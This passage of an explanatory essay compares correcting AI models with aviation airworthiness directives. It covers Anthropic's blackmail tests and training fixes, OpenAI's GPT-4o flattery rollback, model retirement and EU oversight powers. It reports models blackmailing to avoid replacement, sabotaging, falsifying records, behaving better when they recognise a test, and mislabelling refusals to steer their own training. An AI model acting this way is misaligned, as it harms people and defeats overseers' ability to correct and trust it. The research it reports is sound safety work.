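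On the A320, one software update introduced a fault, and airlines removed it by reloading the previous version. OpenAI could not remove the goblin habit just by replacing the model, because the successors shared training signals and data with earlier models. GPT-5.5 had new weights and no Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A developer that retires a faulty model therefore has to check the rewards and examples it plans to reuse.

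The case is one developer's account of a fault of style, so it cannot show how often dangerous faults spread in this way. Goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because a word search finds them in both answers and training data. A word search would not find a tendency to exceed instructions. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report of July 2026, that in coding tests the model went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. To find out whether GPT-5.6 inherited that tendency, OpenAI would have to judge each action against the user's request, then look for the rewards or examples that had encouraged the overreach.

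## Blackmail in tests of Claude: a fix carried into later models

OpenAI's later models picked up the goblin habit from reused training signals and examples. A developer can pass on a correction the same way, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has done so with a far more serious fault. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 usually tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in these tests.

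### The test and its versions

The test takes place in a fictional company, where the model works as an assistant and can read and send email. According to Bölling's *Anthropic finds answer*, the model learns from the messages that another model will soon replace it and that the employee responsible for the switch is having an affair. It can accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair unless the employee cancels the switch. Anthropic calls such a threat agentic misalignment, meaning that a model with tools and some independence harms people in pursuit of a goal.

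The published rates come from different versions of the test, so they do not form a single series. Willison quotes the earliest, from Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on the Claude 4 models. In that version, the system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared Opus 4's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

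A study the following month tested models from several developers. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The fault was therefore not unique to Anthropic's training.

Anthropic later added scenarios in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for a crime. It often reports an average over these and the blackmail scenario. The average was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, and most of the experiments below start from that figure. It can't be compared directly with the 96 percent for Opus 4, because both the model and the test differ.

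### Where the behaviour came from

Anthropic considered two main explanations. Its post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, as OpenAI's had rewarded goblins, or the behaviour might have come from pretraining and persisted through post-training.

Anthropic now favours the second. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tools. This had worked for models that people mainly talked to, but it gave little guidance to a model reading a company's email and deciding what to send. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of this training on a smaller model, the misconduct fell only slightly, then levelled off.

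*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account of the work, suggests that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. In an experiment that supports this, Sonnet 4 was given a scenario about sabotaging cancer research and misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The safety training had apparently tied good conduct to the character called Claude, and it had less effect when the model played another character.

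### Training on near-copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the test, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model had declined to act unethically. Although these examples closely resembled the test, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

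Next they improved the responses by generating them with extra instructions in the system prompt, for instance to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so that the model would learn to answer this way without them. The AI behaved no better in the new responses than in the old ones, but it explained more. In one of the old responses, an AI that oversees boat repairs rules out sabotaging a rival system, but most of its reasoning is about the safety of the vessels. In one of the new ones, an AI explains that changing performance data would be falsification and decides to object through proper channels. Training on such responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

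Earlier Claude models often recognised that blackmail was wrong but decided that their goal justified it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. That may be why examples of good choices without the reasons for them had so little effect.

### Training on advice about other people's dilemmas

In the second kind of training data, a user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automatic defences, because attackers move faster than the staff who must approve each response. Claude declines to name a figure, says the grid's operators and managers should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

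To produce these examples, Claude drafted an answer, then reviewed the whole conversation against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the answer. The table compares the results for Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Amount | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
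| Near-copies of the test, with good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good choices and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on other people's dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data thus achieved the same result as the best near-copies with one twenty-eighth of the text. (The introduction to the technical account gives the final rate as zero, but its detailed results imply about 1 percent.)

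Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which one AI model puts another through many varied situations and looks for bad behaviour. Training on near-copies did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

### Training on documents and stories

The third method is used earlier, before the model has learned to chat. Researchers trained a pretrained model further on documents that Claude had written about its constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking and why it acted as it did. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on a large collection of them and the documents cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

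These percentages cover only blackmail, in models that had received only a little general chat training afterwards. The researchers tested advice on Sonnet 4 after its full training, so the 19 percent does not show that documents work less well than advice.

Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that the training affected their behavior as well as their memory of the text. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Even Opus 4.5 did this, so the training had not fully identified the model with the character the constitution describes.

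### Why less similar data may generalise better

A model trained on near-copies of a test can learn to pass it by following a narrow rule, such as leaving compromising emails alone. That rule doesn't help when the model is tempted to alter a colleague's code. No such rule covers advice about both copyright disputes and power grids. Good answers on both subjects weigh a goal against honesty and other people's right to decide, and the same weighing applies to blackmail.

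The documents and stories may work by changing what the model expects an AI to do. If the model relies on these expectations when a situation is unfamiliar, changing them should improve its conduct in many situations that nobody thought to include in its training.

However, the near-copies and the advice also differed in the quality of their answers, which makes the two hard to compare. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice, misconduct fell only to 19 percent, a worse result than the simplest near-copies achieved with ten times as much text. Advice alone therefore had little effect, but it became efficient once the answers were good. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

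Using training data less similar to the test also makes the score better evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, whether or not these explanations are right. If a developer trains on near-copies of the test, a good score may show only that the model has learned the test.

### What Anthropic passed on

Anthropic used the general methods again when training each production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and did not transfer repaired weights from one model to the next. The versions of Sonnet 4 in the experiments were research models. The training recipe worked somewhat like the amended fuel tank standard after TWA flight 800, which applied to aircraft that nobody had yet designed.

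A training recipe can also become outdated, as Anthropic's chat-based safety training did once its models had tools. Kutasov and colleagues warn that older safety data may not keep up as developers quickly add new kinds of training for skills. In one experiment, they added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task to existing safety exercises. Scores on the three scenarios then improved noticeably faster during training, which suggests that even a little more variety helps.

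A correction must also survive the rest of a model's training. The researchers prepared four versions of a small model, three of which had first learned from the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better beforehand still behaved better afterwards. This was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. The finished models are better evidence, because they went through all of Anthropic's training and still scored zero.

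### Two fixes behind one claim

Anthropic states that every model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score, but it fixed these models in two different ways. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that it trained on near-copies of the test. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 and its successors on them, so their perfect scores are stronger evidence of better conduct.

Sonnet 4.5 shows that a narrow fix can hide wider problems. The model took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts that Anthropic ran from the expanded evaluation. Yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training data. It was still better than its predecessors, and its overall score for misaligned behaviour in the automated audit was more than 50 percent better than Sonnet 4's. The blackmail test alone could not have distinguished Sonnet 4.5 from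 the better models that followed.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the model's behaviour in the three test scenarios as almost perfect, with a handful of bad cases that may have been misunderstandings. These cases may have occurred outside the blackmail scenario, which would make the description consistent with Haiku 4.5's score. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model had so often recognised that it was in a test.

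### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave better than it otherwise would when it detects signs of a test. Sonnet 4.5 questioned or refused suspicious scenarios in about 13 percent of the automated audit's transcripts. Anthropic had expanded its safety training to include situations like those in the tests, and suspects that this is related to the behaviour. This training may therefore have taught the model to recognise tests as well as to pass them.

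To examine this, researchers identified patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content and had grown stronger during training. They then suppressed these patterns while the model worked. Misconduct increased in some tests, but the model still behaved better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 under most settings, and no worse under the worst setting. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement over the older models.

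*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports a later experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0 to about 7 percent. That is far below the rates for Opus 4, so most of the improvement seems real. But researchers cannot be sure that they suppressed all of the recognition, and the rate could be higher in a situation the model believed was real.

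Anthropic chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for its experiments partly because it had pretrained both before publishing the blackmail study, so the study could not have been in their pretraining data. Models pretrained since then could also recognise the scenario because their data may include descriptions of the affair, the emails and the correct response. A score of zero on such a well-known test is weaker evidence than the same score on a new one.

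### What outsiders have confirmed

Two outside organisations tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and Anthropic published their summaries in its system card. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used its own varied scenarios, some built on Anthropic's tools. It found that the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, found no strategic deception in its tasks, compared with rates of up to 12 percent for the comparison models.

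Both groups called their findings preliminary and shared Anthropic's doubt that the results could be taken at face value, since the model's awareness of being tested may have affected them. In the institute's scenarios, the model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained some of the low deception rate.

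These results support the view that Sonnet 4.5 had improved, but that model had the narrow fix. For Opus 4.5 and later models, the zero blackmail rate rests on Anthropic's own statement. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers' models may respond differently to these methods, and that their own tests mainly used small and medium-sized models.

### Other failures in simulated workplaces

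In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, looked for new failures in models from six developers. They placed the models in fictional workplaces, as in the blackmail test, but with different temptations. The table shows the results for Claude models that Anthropic had trained with its general methods.

| Model | Interfered openly with an AI experiment, without permission | Altered records to hide a founder's fraud | Leaked confidential safety data | Gave another model's refusal a false label |
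|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 runs | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62% of 90 calls |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |

The false labels are the clearest case. The researchers asked Claude models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other model had refused a request, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judges learned that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and most of them labelled the refusals as compliant. When the researchers kept the same transcripts but reversed the consequence, so that the false label would weaken refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 percent. The model was therefore choosing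 labels for their effect on training.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced the false labels to between about 7 and 23 percent. Some models then refused to give any label, which the researchers consider acceptable. Giving models the option to decline also helped, but several still returned false labels.

The researchers searched for scenarios in which models would fail, often adjusting a scenario until a particular model failed. The rates therefore do not predict how often models would fail in normal use, and twenty runs are too few to rank the models. But the failures show that the general training left gaps.

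Many of these failures also differ in motive from blackmail. In the original test, the model put its own survival or its assigned goal above other people. Here Claude often broke the rules because it had ethical objections, for example to distressing experiments on AI models. Training a model to reason about its values may encourage this, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, which did not have Anthropic's training, interfered with the experiment in 7 and 8 of 20 runs. False labels were much rarer among other developers' models, at 1 to 14 percent, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

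## Do the conditions behind fleet-wide fixes hold for AI models?

Researchers could find the remaining gaps in Claude's training because they had finished models to test. OpenAI has made learning from each model a policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches what goes wrong and uses the findings in the next. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI used to expect a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. OpenAI therefore treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is weak by today's standards. The company now expects steady progress and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

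Aviation seems to show that this can work. A professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, James Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, compares the AI industry to the early and much more dangerous years of flying. For decades investigators learned mainly from crashes. In 1997 industry, labour and government groups formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looks for trends in flight data before anyone gets hurt. The airlines agreed not to compete on safety, and people who work in aviation can report problems anonymously without fear of punishment. Higgins would like AI companies to set up a similar group, and to give every product a button that sends a report both to the company and to a shared organisation. (OpenAI's post also mentions aerospace, but as a model for layering several safeguards.)

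Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks AI has less time to become safe than aviation had. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100, which at a steady rate means they halved about every seven and a half years. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 in service for 389 days, so seven such models could follow one another in the time aviation needed for one halving. Barak adds that aviation can count safe landings, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

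Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, admire aviation and think AI companies fall far short of its standards. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts the companies' vague assurances with accident reports of nearly 200 pages. It also says that people "can't learn by trial and error this time". If an AI could kill everyone, aviation's record doesn't answer this objection, because after every crash there were people left to investigate and issue orders.

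Faults in current AI models are easier to recover from. For these faults, the comparison depends on whether AI meets the conditions that made airworthiness directives effective: aircraft of a type share a design, they stay in service long enough for a fix to matter, an authority can order the fix, and later designs can incorporate the lesson.

### One set of weights for every user

Before the FAA can order a fix, it has to find that other aircraft of the type probably have the defect too. This step is almost trivial for an AI model, because every copy has the same weights. If one copy's weights make it overuse the word "goblin", every other copy's weights do too.

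Products built on the same weights can differ in their system prompt, tools and other settings. A fault can therefore be present in every copy but appear in only some products. The A320 order raised a similar difficulty, because an aircraft with the suspect software was affected only if it also had certain wing equipment.

A developer that hosts its own model can change it for all users at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, first to release a faulty update and then to reverse it. On 24 and 25 April it updated the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, according to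 the company's account of 2 May.

The episode lasted about five days and required nothing of ChatGPT users, compared with about a month for the A320, where mechanics had to visit each aircraft.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the reward that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no test before the release measured flattery. A more gradual release might not have helped, because the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it.

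Developers can also restrict a model without replacing it. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommends that leading companies prepare "deployment corrections", tools for quickly cutting off some users or functions. If a model misused its access to email, for instance, the developer could disable email and leave the rest running. This resembles a directive that limits how pilots may operate an aircraft until engineers design a repair.

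A change to the hosted model does not reach everyone, however. Software companies that build on OpenAI's models often choose a snapshot, a dated version that stays the same until OpenAI retires it. They do this so that an update cannot break their products, but it also means they do not receive corrections.

Models are harder still to fix once people have downloaded their weights. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. If Google found a fault, it could publish a corrected model and stop offering the old one, but it could not alter or delete existing copies. Like an aircraft manufacturer that has written a service bulletin but has no list of owners, it could not make sure the fix reached everyone.

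For copies to stay identical, the model must also not change in use. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which concerns AI on aircraft, distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. Learned AI finishes training before it enters service. Its designer may collect data in operation and train an update, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so nobody can check every version, and the FAA regards how to assure its safety as a research topic.

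Most of today's chatbots are learned AI, since conversations do not change their weights. Some products store notes about a user and show them to the model later, which can change its answers but not its weights. If developers switched to models that kept learning separately for each customer, the copies would diverge, so a defect in one would be weaker evidence of the same defect in the others. The FAA's second condition would again take some work to establish.

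Even when all copies of a model are identical, engineers may not be able to say what is wrong with them. Boeing's engineers could trace the rudder reversal to one slide moving past its stop. According to the FAA's roadmap, designers normally derive each low-level requirement from a higher one, but training breaks this link because nobody can trace a network's weights back to a requirement. It also becomes difficult to analyse how each part might fail, since the faulty behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". A developer can therefore be certain that every copy has a fault and still not know which change would remove it. OpenAI could avoid this problem with GPT-4o because it had kept an earlier version that behaved better.

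### Service lives of a year or two

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar page by OpenAI list the dates when each company stops serving its models to software developers. The table counts the days to that date from a Claude model's release or from the date in an OpenAI version's name.

| Model | Start | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 672 |
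| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 427 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 (scheduled) | 504 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 785 |
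| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 891 |

The 2025 models last 12 to 17 months. The GPT-4o snapshots will have lasted more than two years, which is long for an AI model, though airliners usually last much longer.

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, so retirement is mainly about computing capacity. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. The GPT-4o snapshots appear to have had only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026, and OpenAI gives no reason on its page. A retirement can also remove other companies' work, because OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions along with the original model.

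How much a fix is worth depends on how much service remains when it arrives. Suppose a design serves for L days, a fault takes d days to come to light, and the fix takes another r days to reach users. The share of the design's life that the fix protects is:

(L − d − r) / L

If an airliner serves for 20 years, a fault appears after 5 and the fix takes 6 more, the fix protects 45 percent of the airliner's life. If a model serves for 389 days, like Opus 4, and users notice a fault after 90 days that the developer corrects in 5, the fix protects 76 percent of the model's life. The model does better on these figures because its developer can install a correction so quickly. But if the fault takes 14 months to find, the model will already have been retired, and only its successors can benefit.

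So the critics' point about short service applies mainly to faults that take a long time to discover. Many faults should appear sooner in a chatbot than in an aircraft, because so many people use the chatbot. Barak cites about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. If Anyone Builds It puts American traffic at more than 44,000 flights a day, so 16 million flights take about a year. A chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would reach 16 million in under four hours.

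Someone still has to notice the fault. An airliner crash is obvious, and investigators usually have the plane's recorders. If a chatbot gave slightly harmful advice to anxious people, each user would see only their own conversation, and the harm might come months later. Having many conversations to examine helps only if the developer knows what to search for, as OpenAI did once it was counting mentions of goblins.

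A long service life also matters less for a model because weights do not wear out. The report cited by If Anyone Builds It concerns an engine fan blade that broke from fatigue after 32,636 flights, which would take about 15 years at six flights a day. Investigators could compare it with 15 other cracked blades, which had made about 33,000 flights on average, so they knew roughly when to expect cracking. Retiring a model after a year does not leave this kind of wear undiscovered. However, a model's surroundings do change as users find new purposes for it and companies connect it to tools that its developer never tested it with.

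Supporters of rapid replacement can also reply that retirement is a fleet-wide fix. On 15 June 2026, requests to Claude Opus 4 began to fail on the platforms Anthropic operates, and any faults in its weights went out of service with it. For the 737, more than 16 years passed between the ground check that revealed a reversing rudder valve and the deadline for the new rudder system. In that time, about 15 models could have served one after another, each for as long as Opus 4 did.

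The reply is right about old weights, but users were still exposed to them before they were retired. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained against blackmail, in September 2025. Opus 4 stayed in service for another 259 days, and Anthropic's accounts of the work describe no repair to it. Boeing did much the same in 1972, when it improved the skin joints on new 737s but relied on inspections for the first 291 aircraft. Those early 737s flew for decades afterward, much longer than Opus 4 stayed in service. Some copies may last longer than the table suggests, since Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates.

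Replacing a model also removes a fault only if the new model does not have it. Each new model may also introduce new faults, so a developer that replaces models every year has to start looking for faults again every year.

Retiring a model could make its faults harder to study. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement brings safety risks and that researchers lose access to models they want to compare. But it has promised to preserve the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. If it does, investigators could run an old model repeatedly on the same input and compare it with a new one, which would give them better evidence than the burnt rudder unit from Colorado Springs. For now, the company decides whether outsiders can do this.

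### Who can order a correction

OpenAI chose on its own to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, and it had good reason to, because users were complaining publicly. A developer has less reason to act when a fault is rare, when it affects people who are not its customers, or when fixing it would delay an important release. A manufacturer can also misjudge a risk, as Boeing now accepts it did with the MD-11 bearing.

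In Europe, a developer's decision is no longer always final. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider meet its legal duties, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can also request measures against that risk. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

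*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for the United States based mainly on the FAA's type certification, would involve the regulator much earlier. A company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. An approved model would come with conditions for its use and instructions for keeping it safe, much as an aircraft's type design includes compulsory inspections.

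| | Airworthiness directive | Commission request | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force since August 2026 | Proposal |
| Who must act | Operators of affected aircraft | The model's provider | The developer |
| What starts it | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design | A breach of duties or concern about a risk | A plan to train above a computing threshold |
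| What it can require | Inspections, repairs or limits on operation | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Experiments before release and safety measures afterwards |

An order to the provider of a hosted model can be more effective than an airworthiness directive. The FAA has to rely on each airline to do the work and keep accurate records. The Turkish DC-10 crashed without a part that the manufacturer's records showed as installed. If the Commission persuades OpenAI to correct a hosted model, OpenAI can make the change for every user.

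The Commission's power is much weaker against downloaded copies. The provider can withdraw the weights from its website, but a request to the provider doesn't by itself bind everyone who runs a copy. Airworthiness directives avoid this problem because they bind operators and countries keep registers of aircraft. A comparable system for AI would need a record of who runs which model.

The Act gives models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. That two-year transition period is short by aviation's standards, but most of these models don't last that long. Anthropic retired Opus 4 more than 13 months before the deadline, and OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-4o snapshots more than six months before it.

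Critics also disagree with OpenAI about how much evidence a developer should need before holding a model back. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's post on iterative deployment leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The FAA does not wait for that kind of proof. It ordered a new rudder system for the 737 because it had good evidence that the design could fail, although nobody had shown how the valve had jammed.

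One objection to compulsory approval is that it would delay corrections. OpenAI needed no permission to restore the old GPT-4o, and waiting a week for it would have left users with the flattering version. The FAA's roadmap accepts that safety assurance limits how often a designer can update learned AI, and says checking should be proportionate. But a developer that returns to an approved version should not need a new approval, just as A320 operators could go straight back to L103+. Approval would mainly delay new versions, including updates like the one that made GPT-4o flattering.

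Regulators could also check small changes less thoroughly than large ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) draws this lesson from the supplemental type certificate, which covers changes to an approved aircraft and requires evidence of how the new part affects the rest. Minor model updates might need little or no oversight, while major ones would lead to a full evaluation. But it is hard to tell beforehand which changes are minor. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did not change the model's name, and MCAS was a small addition to an existing trim system.

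Any update to an AI model, however small, weakens the existing evidence that it is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that retraining, new data or a new tool can each invalidate earlier tests. For safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe, it recommends dating every piece of evidence, linking it to a particular version, and comparing each new version with the one before.

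Outsiders can follow this only if they know which version they are using. An airline mechanic can read the part number on an A320's flight control computer and look it up in EASA's directive. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out questions for judging whether AI providers offer anything similar. The questions are whether a provider discloses which model version runs in its chatbot, whether the public can match that version to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats the evaluation after an update. Without this information, an authority could order a correction but would struggle to verify it.

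### What the next model inherits

An amended certification standard applied the lesson of TWA flight 800 to new designs such as the Boeing 787. AI developers have no standard of this kind, but they can reuse their tests, training-data filters and methods from one model to the next. The blackmail fix is evidence that this can work, but the goblins show that reused rewards and examples can also pass on a fault.

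A successor can also do worse than its predecessor. The flattering GPT-4o was a newer version of a model that had behaved better. In OpenAI's own coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found that Google's Gemma 3 gave harmful answers 34 percent of the time in adversarial tests, compared with 19 percent for Gemma 2 and 12 percent for Gemma 4. However, the study covers only one model family, and its three runs per model are too few for statistical significance.

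Whether a particular weakness passes to a successor model may depend on how the developer made that model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models. Weak points matched almost perfectly between models from the same pretraining run (a correlation of 0.984), but less closely between models from separate runs on the same data (0.811). However, no model had more than about a billion parameters.

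If large models behave similarly, a successor trained further from the same base resembles a derivative aircraft, and a weakness in the old model is a good reason to look for the same one in the new model. After a new pretraining run, the old model's known weaknesses are still worth checking for, but the developer also needs to search for others. An authority could apply the same distinction when deciding how much evidence from the old model to accept.

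Critics doubt that lessons from one system carry over reliably to a different one. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives the example of Mars Observer, a NASA probe lost in 1993. Engineers had learned from earlier probes, but those differed from this one. According to the essay, fuel vapour leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, and no test on Earth would have reproduced those conditions exactly. A model faces a similar change of conditions when it is tested in a fictional company and then given access to a real company's email, especially if it can recognise the test.

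OpenAI partly agrees. In its post, it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. Barak is more hopeful about lessons carrying over than about the time available. He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so what developers learn now should remain relevant. The blackmail results fit his view for the models so far. However, Anthropic's older safety training stopped being enough once its models began using tools, which was a change in how the models were used and not just in their size.

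A developer can stop serving an AI model within hours, whereas nobody could bring the Mars Observer probe back for repair. This advantage holds as long as the model runs on the developer's own computers and the damage so far is reversible. The developer can also hold a model back if it finds in internal tests, for example, that the model does not reliably stay within its instructions.

Such a decision depends on having a test that reveals the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work on tasks for long periods, that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI had given a limited number of its own people access to the model, and it paused their access after these failures. It used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows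 a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The trial was more like a flight test than regular service, because only the company's own staff used the model and the company could stop using it when something went wrong. The new evaluations can be run on every later model, including ones with different weights, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed during the trial.
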